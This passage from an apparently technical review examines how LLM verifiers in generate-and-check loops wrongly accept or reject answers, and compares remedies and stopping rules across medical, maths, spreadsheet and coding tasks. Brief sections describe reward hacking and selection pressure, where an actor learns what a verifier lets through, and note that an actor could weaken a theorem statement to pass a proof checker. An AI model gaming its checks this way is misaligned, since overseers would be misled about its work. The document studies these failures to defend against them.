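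How often a verifier rejects right answers can depend as much on the task as on the model. GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of valid plans in Blocksworld and 97.1% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with the names changed. The unfamiliar wording seems to have kept GPT-4 from following the plans, so it rejected them. The medical models apparently accepted answers they couldn't follow.

Prompts and decision rules can also reverse the pattern. In Madaan and colleagues' self-refinement experiments, ChatGPT approved 94% of its solutions to maths word problems. With Huang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers to the same kind of problem. In the self-localization study, the models and questions stayed the same, but the false rejection rate was 5.4% or 69.1% depending on how many of nine checks had to be negative for a rejection.

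Starting accuracy affects which error is more common, even when the error rates are equal. Suppose a verifier misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. GPT-4's first answers were right on 191 of 200 GSM8K problems, so this verifier would wrongly reject about 19 answers and wrongly accept about one. If only 41% of the 200 answers were right, as in the medical loop, it would wrongly reject about 8 and wrongly accept about 12. Counting mistakes can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing error rates.

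Finally, a verifier can judge an answer only against the information it has. In the earlier airline example, a verifier without the baggage policy rejected a correct booking. In the stress tests of Wu and colleagues, the actor had the wrong information, while the verifier still had the original question. The verifier could catch the resulting errors only by noticing that the answer was for a different problem.

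## Designs that give the verifier independent evidence

A verifier that shares the actor's mistake needs information the actor didn't have, but one that is swayed by seeing the actor's answer may already have enough information and only need to use it before seeing that answer. The designs below are ordered roughly from those that add no new evidence to those that get evidence from outside the model.

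### A fresh reader and a standard written in advance

The simplest change is to give the verifier less information. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a mathematics agent that Liu helped build. Its actor works in one long context, so it can draw on partial results and dead ends. Each draft proof goes to a verifier that starts in a new context and sees only the draft and its references. It lists critical errors, gaps and hints for repair, and the loop continues until the verifier finds no errors or gaps.

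A fresh context stops the actor's reasoning from persuading the verifier, but it can't reveal an error that both make. The medical verifiers of Jin and colleagues also worked in fresh contexts and still accepted most wrong answers. Liu does not compare Rethlas with and without the separation. *More Rounds, More Noise* found that further rounds of review reduced the benefit of a fresh context, which is a reason to use a new reader for each draft.

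In self-grounded verification, the method of Andrade and colleagues, the verifier sets a standard before it sees the attempt. It first receives the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the whole attempt and judges it using that description. In the earlier shopping example, the description might include sorting the results by price, the step that the agent skipped.

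The method caught more failures and raised the accuracy of verdicts by up to 14 percentage points. Andrade and colleagues also used it to supervise agents while they worked. Task completion rose by 9 points for a web agent, 5 for a desktop agent and 8 for a robot controller that had to hang up a tool. These agents could go back and try something else when the verifier objected, so they had a chance to fix the errors it caught.

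The method is meant to reduce the influence of the shown answer, and it requires one extra call. It can't help when the model's own standard contains the actor's mistake. In the medical tests, it also made the verifier reject more correct answers.

### A test that separates two answers

Jin and colleagues first tried giving their medical verifiers a better view of the evidence. They used 194 model-question pairs from the SLAKE dataset, with annotations showing which part of the image mattered. Marking that region lowered acceptance by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 for right ones. Cropping the image to the region lowered it by 13.7 points for wrong answers and 23.8 for right ones. Neither change made the verifiers measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

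MirageCheck tries to remedy false verification by looking for an observation that would differ depending on which of two answers is right. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers that an ordinary verifier has accepted. For example, if a chest X-ray shows a collapsed right lung but the actor answers "the left lung" and the ordinary verifier accepts, MirageCheck rechecks that answer.

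1. In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing the candidate. This time it answers "the right lung", which becomes the rival.
2. In a step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Which side of the picture has a dark area without lung markings?"
3. In Measure, the model sees the image and this question in a fresh context, but neither answer. It records "the left side of the picture", and the system freezes that observation.
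4. In Bind, the model sees the observation and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which was the candidate. A patient's right side appears on the left of the picture, so it should choose "the right lung".
5. The chosen answer isn't the candidate, so the system cancels the acceptance.

The rival only determines what to look for, so it doesn't count as a vote against the candidate. The procedure can still miss the error. If the model answers "the left lung" again in step 1, Contrast has no disagreement to work with. If the model mixes up the sides in Bind, a correct observation will lead it back to the wrong answer.

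The table compares MirageCheck with the ordinary check and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives, CausalLens and ClearSight, increase the image's influence while the model writes its verdict. The percentages are averages over the six models and five datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *J* |
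|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.9% | 16.1% | 0.11 |
| Answering again and comparing | 89.6% | 5.2% | 0.05 |
| CausalLens | 64.0% | 25.9% | 0.10 |
| ClearSight | 63.2% | 27.1% | 0.10 |
| Self-grounded verification | 58.9% | 25.6% | 0.16 |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% | 0.22 |

MirageCheck accepted 39.51% of wrong answers, compared with 58.89% for the best alternative, self-grounded verification. It reversed about 46% of the ordinary check's false acceptances, but also about 26% of its correct ones. The two image-strengthening methods made the verifier stricter without making its verdicts more informative. MirageCheck roughly doubled *J* to 0.22, which is still low.

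The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's two sets of averages differ. In the averages by dataset, given above, MirageCheck's *J* is 19.4 points higher than that of self-grounded verification. In the averages by model, *J* is 59.4% for MirageCheck and 44.8% for self-grounded verification, and the abstract uses this gap of 14.6 points. Both sets should average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so they probably come from different versions of the results.

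The benefit nearly disappears on the hardest questions. On the expert-level MedXpertQA, MirageCheck accepted about 46% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, and its verdicts were slightly less informative than the ordinary check's.

### Where the improvement comes from

Random cancellation of acceptances can't raise *J*, because it shrinks the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Jin and colleagues confirmed this on PMC-VQA, where random cancellation lowered *J* from 0.13 to 0.11, while MirageCheck reached 0.28. They describe the random control as matching MirageCheck's number of rejections, but the control's error rates imply that it cancelled only about 9% of acceptances, far fewer than MirageCheck did.

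Disagreement with a fresh answer explains only a small part of that gain. Cancelling acceptances whenever a fresh answer disagreed left false acceptance on PMC-VQA at 64.9%, whereas MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. Either MirageCheck's rival answers differ from the candidates much more often than the fresh answers did, or MirageCheck also cancels acceptances when there is no real disagreement.

The researchers also removed one step at a time on part of PathVQA. The full procedure accepted 53.0% of wrong answers there. Removing Contrast raised that to 72.4%, and removing either Measure or Bind raised it to 68.8%. The researchers call Contrast the most important step, which is true for false acceptance. But removing Bind did more damage overall, leaving the verifier with a *J* of −0.09, which is worse than chance.

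Hiding the answers had a smaller effect than providing the steps. When the observer in Measure could see both answers, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing the candidate's identity in Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

A small experiment by Jin and colleagues shows why the evidence has to fit the question. They used 40 images with a marked box and asked questions such as whether the box's centre lay in the left or right half. Five models judged proposed answers with no extra fact, with the box's true vertical position, or with its true horizontal position. The horizontal position was relevant to left-or-right questions, and the vertical position to upper-or-lower ones. The models gave correct verdicts in 48% of attempts without a fact, 44% with the irrelevant coordinate and 57% with the relevant one.

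The models did better when given the relevant coordinate, but 57% is very low for a prompt containing a number that settles the question. Small models can evidently fail to use decisive evidence even when they don't have to find it, so improving Measure alone would not remove all false acceptances.

MirageCheck also uses far more computation than a single check, averaging 9.17 model calls per question on two of the datasets. To test whether extra calls alone would help, the researchers compared it with the nine votes and nine fresh solutions described earlier. MirageCheck accepted 55.8% of wrong answers and rejected 24.8% of right ones, giving a *J* of 0.19. The vote rejected only 10.8% of right answers, but its *J* was lower, at 0.13.

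Missing verdicts and the lack of variation among the nine votes both weaken that comparison. MirageCheck gave a verdict in 2,246 of 2,400 cases, the vote in 2,034 and the repeated solutions in 1,364. The error rates cover only the cases with a verdict from all three, and those cases may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Fewer false acceptances without more right answers

MirageCheck cut cumulative false acceptance in the five-turn medical loop from 87.67% to 42.72%, but accuracy barely changed, rising from 41.20% to 41.27%. Over 6,000 runs, that is a net gain of about four correct answers.

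When the verifier rejects a wrong answer for lack of support, the actor still has to find a better one. Rejection implies the other answer on a yes-or-no question, but an open question still has many possible answers, and the same model has to choose among them from the same image. These models seldom corrected an error even when they answered afresh, so most rejected answers had little chance of becoming right.

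MirageCheck finished with about 161 more right answers than the ordinary loop, which ended at 38.58% accuracy. Since accuracy with MirageCheck ended where it started, the gain mostly reflects a smaller net loss of right answers. Of the 30 combinations, 21 finished higher with MirageCheck, two were equal and seven finished lower. Nearly a third of the total gain came from one combination, Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD, which finished at 59.5% with MirageCheck and 34.0% with ordinary checks.

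MedGemma was the exception, as its cumulative false acceptance rate rose on three of the five datasets, from 66.7% to 82.9% on PathVQA, from 78.4% to 80.7% on VQA-RAD and from 94.9% to 99.4% on PMC-VQA. In the single-check test, MirageCheck had lowered MedGemma's false acceptance from 77% to 52%. Later checks in the loop seem to have accepted many answers that the first check rejected.

Phi-4-Multimodal's results are harder to explain. MirageCheck accepted 37.6% of the model's wrong answers in a single check, but the cumulative acceptance rate for wrong answers after five checks was below 3% on every dataset. A cumulative rate can't be lower than the rate at the first check if the procedure and answers are the same. The loop may have used a stricter version of MirageCheck, or counted missing verdicts as rejections. The published loop results omit false rejection rates, so Phi-4's low figure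 could come from the verifier rejecting nearly every answer.

A system gains more from such a verifier if it can withhold answers that don't pass. In the earlier example of 100 medical answers, the ordinary verifier accepted 33 right ones and 42 wrong ones. MirageCheck would accept about 25 right and 23 wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 44% to 52%, and the system would return nothing for about half the questions.

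### A second model and a different code path

Using another model as the verifier can reduce shared error, and Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the actor and verifier came from different model families. The second model still needs to see the result clearly. In a vendor's evaluation of its own product, Dastidar tested a business agent that combines a separate verifier with a program that recalculates the agent's spreadsheets.

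The spreadsheet check addresses a particular blind spot. The agent writes formulas through a software library that stores them without computing their values, so it never sees the results. The loop therefore works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, a separate spreadsheet program, recalculates every formula.
3. The system reads the resulting values back through a different code path.
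4. A verifier of about 4 billion parameters compares these values with the task.
5. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude makes a correction and the verifier checks again.

On 397 of the 400 tasks in a spreadsheet benchmark, the loop ran with these results:

| | Spreadsheet right | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier rejected | 0 | 8 |

The verifier did not reject any correct spreadsheets, but it accepted 32 of the 40 wrong ones (80%). Claude fixed six of the eight errors the verifier flagged, which raised the score by 1.5 points, from 89.75% to 91.25%. Better prompts and supporting software had already added 9.5 points, so the check accounted for a small part of the system's total improvement.

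The low false rejection rate means the loop has almost no chance of damaging right answers. But recalculation can only show what a formula produces. If Claude misunderstood which rows to add up, the formula will run correctly and the total will still be wrong. Dastidar had not yet classified the 32 missed errors, so it's unclear how many were of this kind. The agent also changed its workbook after the first iteration in 26 tasks, but the verifier flagged only eight, so the table may not count every intervention.

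When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the verifier, the number of repaired spreadsheets fell from six to two. Dastidar argues that a model tends to rationalize what it has just written. The evidence is weak because each version was run only once and the results differed by four tasks. The swap also replaced a verifier trained for spreadsheets with a general model, so the drop could come from losing independence or specialization. Testing a model from another company without spreadsheet training would have helped distinguish the two. The small verifier wasn't fully independent, because its training included explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6.

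The same system uses a different small model to check questions for false premises. On 100 questions with invented premises, the full system correctly rejected 97 or 98, depending on the main model. When the main model did this check itself, the rate fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, again in single runs. The system also answered all 100 legitimate expert questions, so the check didn't work simply by refusing difficult ones. The test would have been harder if those legitimate questions had been designed to look suspicious.

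The company estimates that a call to either small verifier costs about a tenth as much as the same call to the main model. The evaluation didn't measure the extra delay.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Training can improve a verifier before the loop begins if the training data contains better evidence than the model's own verdicts. Luo and colleagues developed such a method, called student-conditioned verification distillation, for terminal agents. The student is a small model, and the teacher is the stronger GLM-5.2.

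The student works on a task until it has a complete first solution. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any errors and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the final solution passes the task's official tests. They then remove the teacher's instructions and train the student to reproduce the teacher's part of the run.

In a common alternative, the teacher does the whole task, but the student then sees checks of the teacher's solutions, whose mistakes may differ from the student's own. The table compares the two methods on TerminalBench2.1. Both methods use the same training tasks and the same number of examples.

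| Student | Before training | Trained on whole teacher runs | Trained on teacher's checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The difference was even larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs unlike the training tasks. Training on whole teacher runs lowered success by 6 to 26 points. Student-conditioned training lowered it by 2.2 points for the smallest model and raised it by 2.2 and 4.3 points for the other two.

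In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, Luo and colleagues changed only which model wrote the first solution. The success rate was 33.3% when the student wrote it and 29.2% when the teacher did. Results varied by one to two points between runs, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

These gains don't show that false acceptance fell, because the paper reports no error detection rate for the trained models. Across the three students, first solutions were correct 5.5 points more often, and the net improvement after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Better repair could explain the second figure just as well as better checking. Fewer than 2% of runs went from a correct first solution to a wrong final one.

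The method can teach the student checks it would not have thought of, including checks for errors it commonly makes. But the student may still miss a misreading when it writes both the solution and the test. The trained models generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, but they took fewer turns and reread less of their history, so on tasks that all versions could solve, total token use was slightly to substantially lower than before training. Building the data required a stronger model and official tests, which many real tasks lack.

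### Proposing errors and checking each one

A single verdict on a long proof is unreliable because the proof can contain one bad step among hundreds of sound ones. Liu describes OSVerify, which divides the work between two agents. An error proposer splits the proof into parts and lists everything that might be wrong. An error validator then examines each suspected error with the full proof available and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial.

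The proposer can raise objections freely because the validator removes the unfounded ones. This division relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. Similarly, Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct errors once they knew where they were.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions each method accepted when OSVerify's developers allowed it to reject at most 5% of right ones. They deliberately used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model by late-2026 standards, for every method, to imitate problems that a model can't reliably solve. The last row uses a validator trained on labelled errors.

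| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

A value of 100% means the method could stay within the limit only by passing everything. OSVerify outperformed voting on all three sets, and Liu reports that it also did so whenever the two used the same number of tokens. Training helped greatly on competition problems (Putnam100), slightly on research problems (FirstProof-Eval) and not at all on Hard2Verify.

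The sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 right solutions, so keeping false rejections below 5% means rejecting at most two, one and one of them. With so few solutions, the actual false rejection rate could easily be above 5% even if the measured rate is below it.

For stronger models working on research papers, the evidence comes from selected cases. In one, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. In another, OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol found an error in a number theory draft after 12 rounds of checks by Claude and GPT-6 Astra had found none.

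OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. These cases show that a second method can catch errors that several ordinary reviews missed, but not how many errors OSVerify missed in the same papers.

The design makes the verifier look for specific faults before the overall argument can persuade it. The proposer and validator can still miss the same faults, especially if they use the same model. Liu estimates that a review takes one to five hours.

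### Mathematics agents that build on checked results

Generate-and-check loops have produced research mathematics that single models didn't. One such loop, Rethlas, was asked to prove or disprove the conjecture that all zeros of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of matroids lie on the negative real axis, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the web version of the model Rethlas uses, didn't finish after two prompts.

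In another case, Rethlas proved a general statement about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. Rethlas's proof still contained a small mistake. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it cited a survey instead. The survey's version left out the part the proof relied on. The verifier had instructions to check references but wrongly accepted the proof.

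Danus, a later system, divides a problem among several agents and stores accepted results in a *fact graph*. Each fact has a statement, a proof and links to the facts it depends on. Workers submit facts and the verifier approves them. Neither can do both, because the software limits which tools each agent can use.

The graph makes checked results available to every worker, so a false acceptance can spread widely. It also makes an error easier to remove, because withdrawing a fact removes everything that depends on it, but someone or something must first discover that the fact is wrong.

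One Danus run accepted 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. Suppose that 1% of accepted facts were wrong, independently. The chance that all 499 were right would be 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. For that chance to reach 90%, fewer than one accepted fact in 4,700 could be wrong. Some mistakes would be repairable and a final review might catch others, but a verifier good enough for a short proof may be far too weak for a long one. Liu cites occasional false acceptances in Danus as a reason for building OSVerify.

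Before Danus solved that problem, Rethlas had tried it three times, and its verifier accepted none of the drafts. So a loop that fails can still be useful if it returns no answer instead of a wrong one.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of checking. The Danus run used seven workers over about five days, while GPT-5.5 Pro received the prompt through a web page. The agents could also search the literature, save notes and try several approaches. Liu chose the cases from systems that Liu helped to develop.

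The tasks probably help too. A written proof shows each step of its reasoning, so a verifier can point to a particular gap for the actor to work on. The medical verifiers saw only a short answer and an image, and their actors rarely found a better answer.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof checking replaces the language model's verdict with a mechanical check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the actor writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, apart from possible faults in the software itself. A persuasive argument or a shared misunderstanding can't make an invalid step pass.

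The kernel can't tell whether the statement means what the user intended. The clinic's error shows how this can happen. In a year that isn't a leap year, 3 March is day 62 and 17 April is day 107. An actor could write:

```lean
def hireDays (first last : Nat) : Nat := last - first

theorem clinic : hireDays 62 107 = 45 := rfl
```

Lean accepts the theorem because 107 − 62 is 45, but the clinic still has to pay for 46 days. The mistake is in the definition, which should add 1 to include the first day. A loop that stopped here would lock in the same wrong answer as before, even though the proof is valid.

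Research mathematics has the same problem on a much larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion with an external force, together with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Running the checker again can't settle this, so people have to compare the statement and its definitions with the original claim.

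Formal checking also rejects arguments that a human would consider nearly right. In the earlier Coq example from Luo and colleagues, the agent applied one equation in the wrong direction. The error message showed the two expressions that failed to match, which gave the agent much of what it needed to correct the mistake. Formally checking research results takes much more work, because someone must first translate the whole argument and any missing background into the formal language.

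An actor that controls the statement could also weaken it to make the proof easier. Rethlas guards against this in its informal proofs by requiring the final theorem to appear in its original wording, and Danus finishes only when the original statement enters its graph. A formal loop can use the same protection if someone writes and checks the statement before the actor starts.

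## Rules for accepting, revising or stopping

Even a verifier with good evidence makes some mistakes, so a loop needs a rule for what to do after each verdict. The loop can return the answer, send it back for revision, or stop without returning an answer.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

In a loop that stops at the first acceptance, each failed repair gives the verifier another chance to pass a wrong answer. Most right answers pass early and leave the loop, so wrong answers make up a larger share of those that remain.

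The table shows this effect in the earlier worked example, where half of the first answers to 100 tasks were right. It splits the acceptances by round.

| Round | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 69% |
| 2 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 57% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 54% |

Whether the later rounds are worth running depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5. The first round gains 15 points and the second loses 1.5, so the loop should stop after one check and return nothing for the other 35 tasks. If the penalty is 2.5 points, even the first round loses 5, and it would be better not to use the loop.

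A round limit caps the time and money a loop can use, but reaching the limit is no evidence that an answer is good. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, five forced revisions by the same small model helped on ordinary maths problems but did great harm when the actor received altered questions. A lower limit would not have been safe for the altered questions either, since a single forced revision cut accuracy from 70.0% to 24.6%.

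### More attempts against the same verifier

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simpler loop, in which a model writes new programs until one passes a set of unit tests. The tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. To find out which passing programs were correct, the researchers ran them on extended versions of both collections with many more tests.

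Resampling has an accuracy limit that extra attempts can't raise. Suppose that on one task, 20% of a model's programs are right and pass, 10% are wrong but pass, and 70% fail. Two thirds of the passing programs are right, so the loop can't be right more than two thirds of the time, however many attempts it gets. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would do better. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Passing programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

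The researchers then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. These calculations included no penalty for computation, so the low limits come entirely from the penalty for accepting wrong programs.

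The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, although each attempt was independent of the last. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remained. For some model families, the rise was slow and the best limits on attempts were much higher, but Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their tests were written by people and never rejected a correct program, so tests written by a model could give worse results.

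*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later found a similar limit in mathematics. Accuracy generally rose with more samples, but the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted, so more sampling did not remove the faults that automatic grading missed.

An actor that receives feedback can also learn what the verifier lets through. *Selection pressure* is the tendency of a search to favour whatever scores well, including wrong answers the verifier scores highly by mistake. Even without feedback, if a verifier accepts 2% of wrong candidates and an actor submits 50 different wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the verdicts are independent. An actor that can see which changes raised its score may need far fewer attempts.

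Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a score rises without a matching rise in quality. Two 2024 papers applied the term to loops like these: *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues) and *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues). "In-context" means that the feedback changes the model's behaviour through its prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that scores in a feedback loop can diverge from true quality.

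### Weighing repair against damage

VRR-Stop, the stopping rule that Wu and colleagues propose, compares the likely benefit of one more revision with the likely harm. (VRR stands for verify-repair-repeat.) The rule keeps a *belief*, *b*, which is the estimated probability that the current answer is right. One more revision would repair the answer with probability (1 − *b*)α and damage it with probability *b*β, so the actor should revise only if

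(1 − *b*)α > *b*β

This is the same as saying that *b* is below α/(α + β), the fixed point of a loop that revises every answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any check, set *b* to the share of first answers that are usually right.
2. Ask the verifier about the answer eight times and update *b* from the votes.
3. If (1 − *b*)α is not greater than *b*β, return the answer.
4. Otherwise revise the answer, set *b* to (1 − β)*b* + α(1 − *b*) to allow for repair and damage, and go back to step 2. After five revisions, return the current answer.

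The update in step 2 is easiest to follow using the odds, *b*/(1 − *b*). Each acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − ρ₁)/ρ₀, and each rejection by ρ₁/(1 − ρ₀).

In the GSM8K problem described earlier, the right answer was $75, and the verifier accepted it in four of eight checks. In this setting, 70% of first answers were right, and the measured rates were ρ₀ = 0.364, ρ₁ = 0.177, α = 0.320 and β = 0.786. The actor should revise only if *b* is below 0.320/1.106, or 28.9%.

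The odds that the answer is right start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Each acceptance multiplies them by 2.26 and each rejection by 0.278. After four of each, the odds are 0.37 and *b* is 26.8%. The probability that the answer is wrong and one more revision repairs it is 0.732 × 0.320 = 0.234, and the probability that it is right and the revision damages it is 0.268 × 0.786 = 0.211. Repair is slightly more likely, so the rule sends the right answer back for revision. If one of the four rejections had been an acceptance, *b* would have been 75% and the loop would have returned $75.

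The actor, working from an altered question, changed the answer to $40. Before the verifier votes on this answer, *b* is 29.2%. The verifier accepted $40 in six of eight checks, which raises *b* to 81%, so the loop returns the wrong answer. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses rates averaged over many problems. On this problem, the verifier accepted the wrong answer at a higher rate than the right one.

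In practice a loop has to estimate these rates. Wu and colleagues estimated α and β from at most 300 pairs of answers before and after revision, with labels showing which were right. They estimated the verifier's error rates from vote counts, without labels. To do this, they assumed that the answers form two groups, one of which the verifier accepts more often, and treated that group as the right answers.

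The table shows the results for 500 problems in this setting, where the actor received altered questions.

| Rule | Right at the end | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when more than half of the votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of eight votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop with estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
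| The same rule with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

VRR-Stop beat five forced revisions by 60.6 points, but those revisions were so harmful that almost any rule that stopped early would have beaten them. It gained only 2.2 points over no revision (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8), so it may not have helped at all. Requiring seven favourable votes lowered accuracy to 56.2% because it sent more correct answers back to the actor, which usually made them wrong.

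The rule did better with estimated rates than with the true ones, probably because the estimate of ρ₀ happened to be 0.19 too low, which made favourable votes look more trustworthy. With that estimate and the other rates unchanged, the four votes for $75 would have given a belief of 71%, and the loop would have returned the right answer.

On ordinary questions, where revision was mostly safe, VRR-Stop raised accuracy from 74.0% to 84.5%, but revising five times raised it to 87.5%. VRR-Stop looks only one revision ahead and assumes the rates stay the same, so it can miss a later change. In the six-round test where the questions changed at round three, it finished at 69.3%, while stopping every run after round two would have given 86.7%.

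### When the estimates fail

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts had a *J* of 0.03. This means the verifier accepted right and wrong answers about equally often, so vote counts couldn't separate them. The method estimated the false rejection rate at 27% with 120 samples and 7.7% with 300, so more data moved the estimate further from the true rate of 60.9%.

A right answer would typically receive about three of eight votes from this verifier. With the true rates, three votes leave *b* at about 80%, where it started. With the mistaken estimate, they lower it to about 0.2%, because a right answer now seems almost certain to pass each check. The rule therefore sends most right answers back, and this actor damaged 94% of the right answers it revised. Accuracy fell from 80.3% without revision to 22.3%. (Wu and colleagues write that the bad estimate inflated the belief, but an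 inflated belief would have stopped the loop sooner.)

Their fallback, VRR-Guard, needs no estimated rates. It starts with the first answer as the incumbent, and the actor keeps revising. A new answer replaces the incumbent only if it gets at least five more favourable votes out of eight than the incumbent did, and the loop returns the incumbent at the end. In the example above, the right answer, $75, had four votes. $40 would have needed nine to replace it, but only eight are cast, so the loop would have kept $75.

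| Setting | Never revise | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral-7B | 50.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K altered, Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| BFCL single call, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

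VRR-Guard restored Llama's accuracy to 79.3% and never scored more than two points below the accuracy without revision. The vote margin was essential there, since choosing the answer with the most votes lowered accuracy by 45 points. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by replaying these same seven settings, so the results may overstate how well it works. They also decided in advance which rule suited each setting and did not test a system that switches between rules automatically.

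VRR-Guard's protection against damage also preserves wrong answers. An incumbent with four or more votes can never be replaced, because no challenger can receive more than eight. At the false acceptance rate from the ordinary GSM8K setting, about half of wrong first answers would get at least four votes if the votes were independent. VRR-Guard can therefore produce lock-in by design. It suits a loop where revision does more harm than good, but a loop with a good actor and many wrong first answers would lose much of the benefit of revision.

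### An error budget for the whole run

Hegazy and colleagues treat stopping as a statistical testing problem. They limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of accepted proposals that are wrong, counting a run that accepts nothing as zero. If the loop returns only one proposal, the rate is the probability that a run ends in a false acceptance.

The method measures the evidence for each proposal with an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal is therefore unlikely to get a large e-value. For example, its chance of getting one of 500 or more is at most 1 in 500.

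1. Collect complete past runs of the loop, with the verifier's score and the true label for every proposal. Divide the runs into two sets.
2. For each new proposal, look up the wrong proposals from the same round in the first set. Use the labelled data to estimate a ratio for each score, showing how much more typical it is of right proposals than of wrong ones.
3. Divide the new proposal's ratio by the total for the whole group, including itself, and multiply by the size of the group. This gives the e-value.
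4. Spread the error budget over the rounds. With a budget of 10% and 50 rounds, each round gets 0.2%, so a single proposal needs an e-value of at least 1/0.002, or 500.
5. Use the second set of past runs to choose a multiplier that makes this threshold less strict while keeping the error rate within the budget.
6. Accept proposals that meet the threshold, and stop once there are enough of them or the rounds run out.

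For example, suppose the new proposal has a ratio of 30 and the 99 past wrong proposals have ratios that add up to 70. The e-value is 100 × 30/100, or 30. If the new proposal is also wrong, it is just another member of the group, and the average e-value across all 100 is 1.

The past runs came from the same adaptive actor, so their wrong proposals include some that had already benefited from the verifier's feedback. The method compares each new proposal with others from the same stage of the search, which allows for selection pressure without modeling how the actor exploits the verifier.

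Step 5 matters because the basic threshold can be almost impossible to meet. An e-value can't exceed the size of the comparison group, so with 100 past runs it can never reach a threshold of 500. A multiplier of 10 would lower that threshold to 50. Because the new run's errors are unknown, the method looks for a multiplier that is safe for every error pattern the run could have. If there isn't one, the loop accepts nothing.

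The false discovery rate at the stopping point is guaranteed not to exceed the budget, however the actor adapts to the verdicts during a run. This guarantee requires the past runs and the new run to be independent runs of the same process, with labels from a trusted check. A new model, a changed prompt, a different mix of tasks or an actor that keeps learning from one run to the next can break that condition.

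The guarantee is also limited because it bounds the share of false acceptances among all runs, not among the runs that return an answer. With a budget of 10%, up to 100 of 1,000 runs may end in a false acceptance on average. If only 200 of the 1,000 runs return an answer, half of those answers could be wrong.

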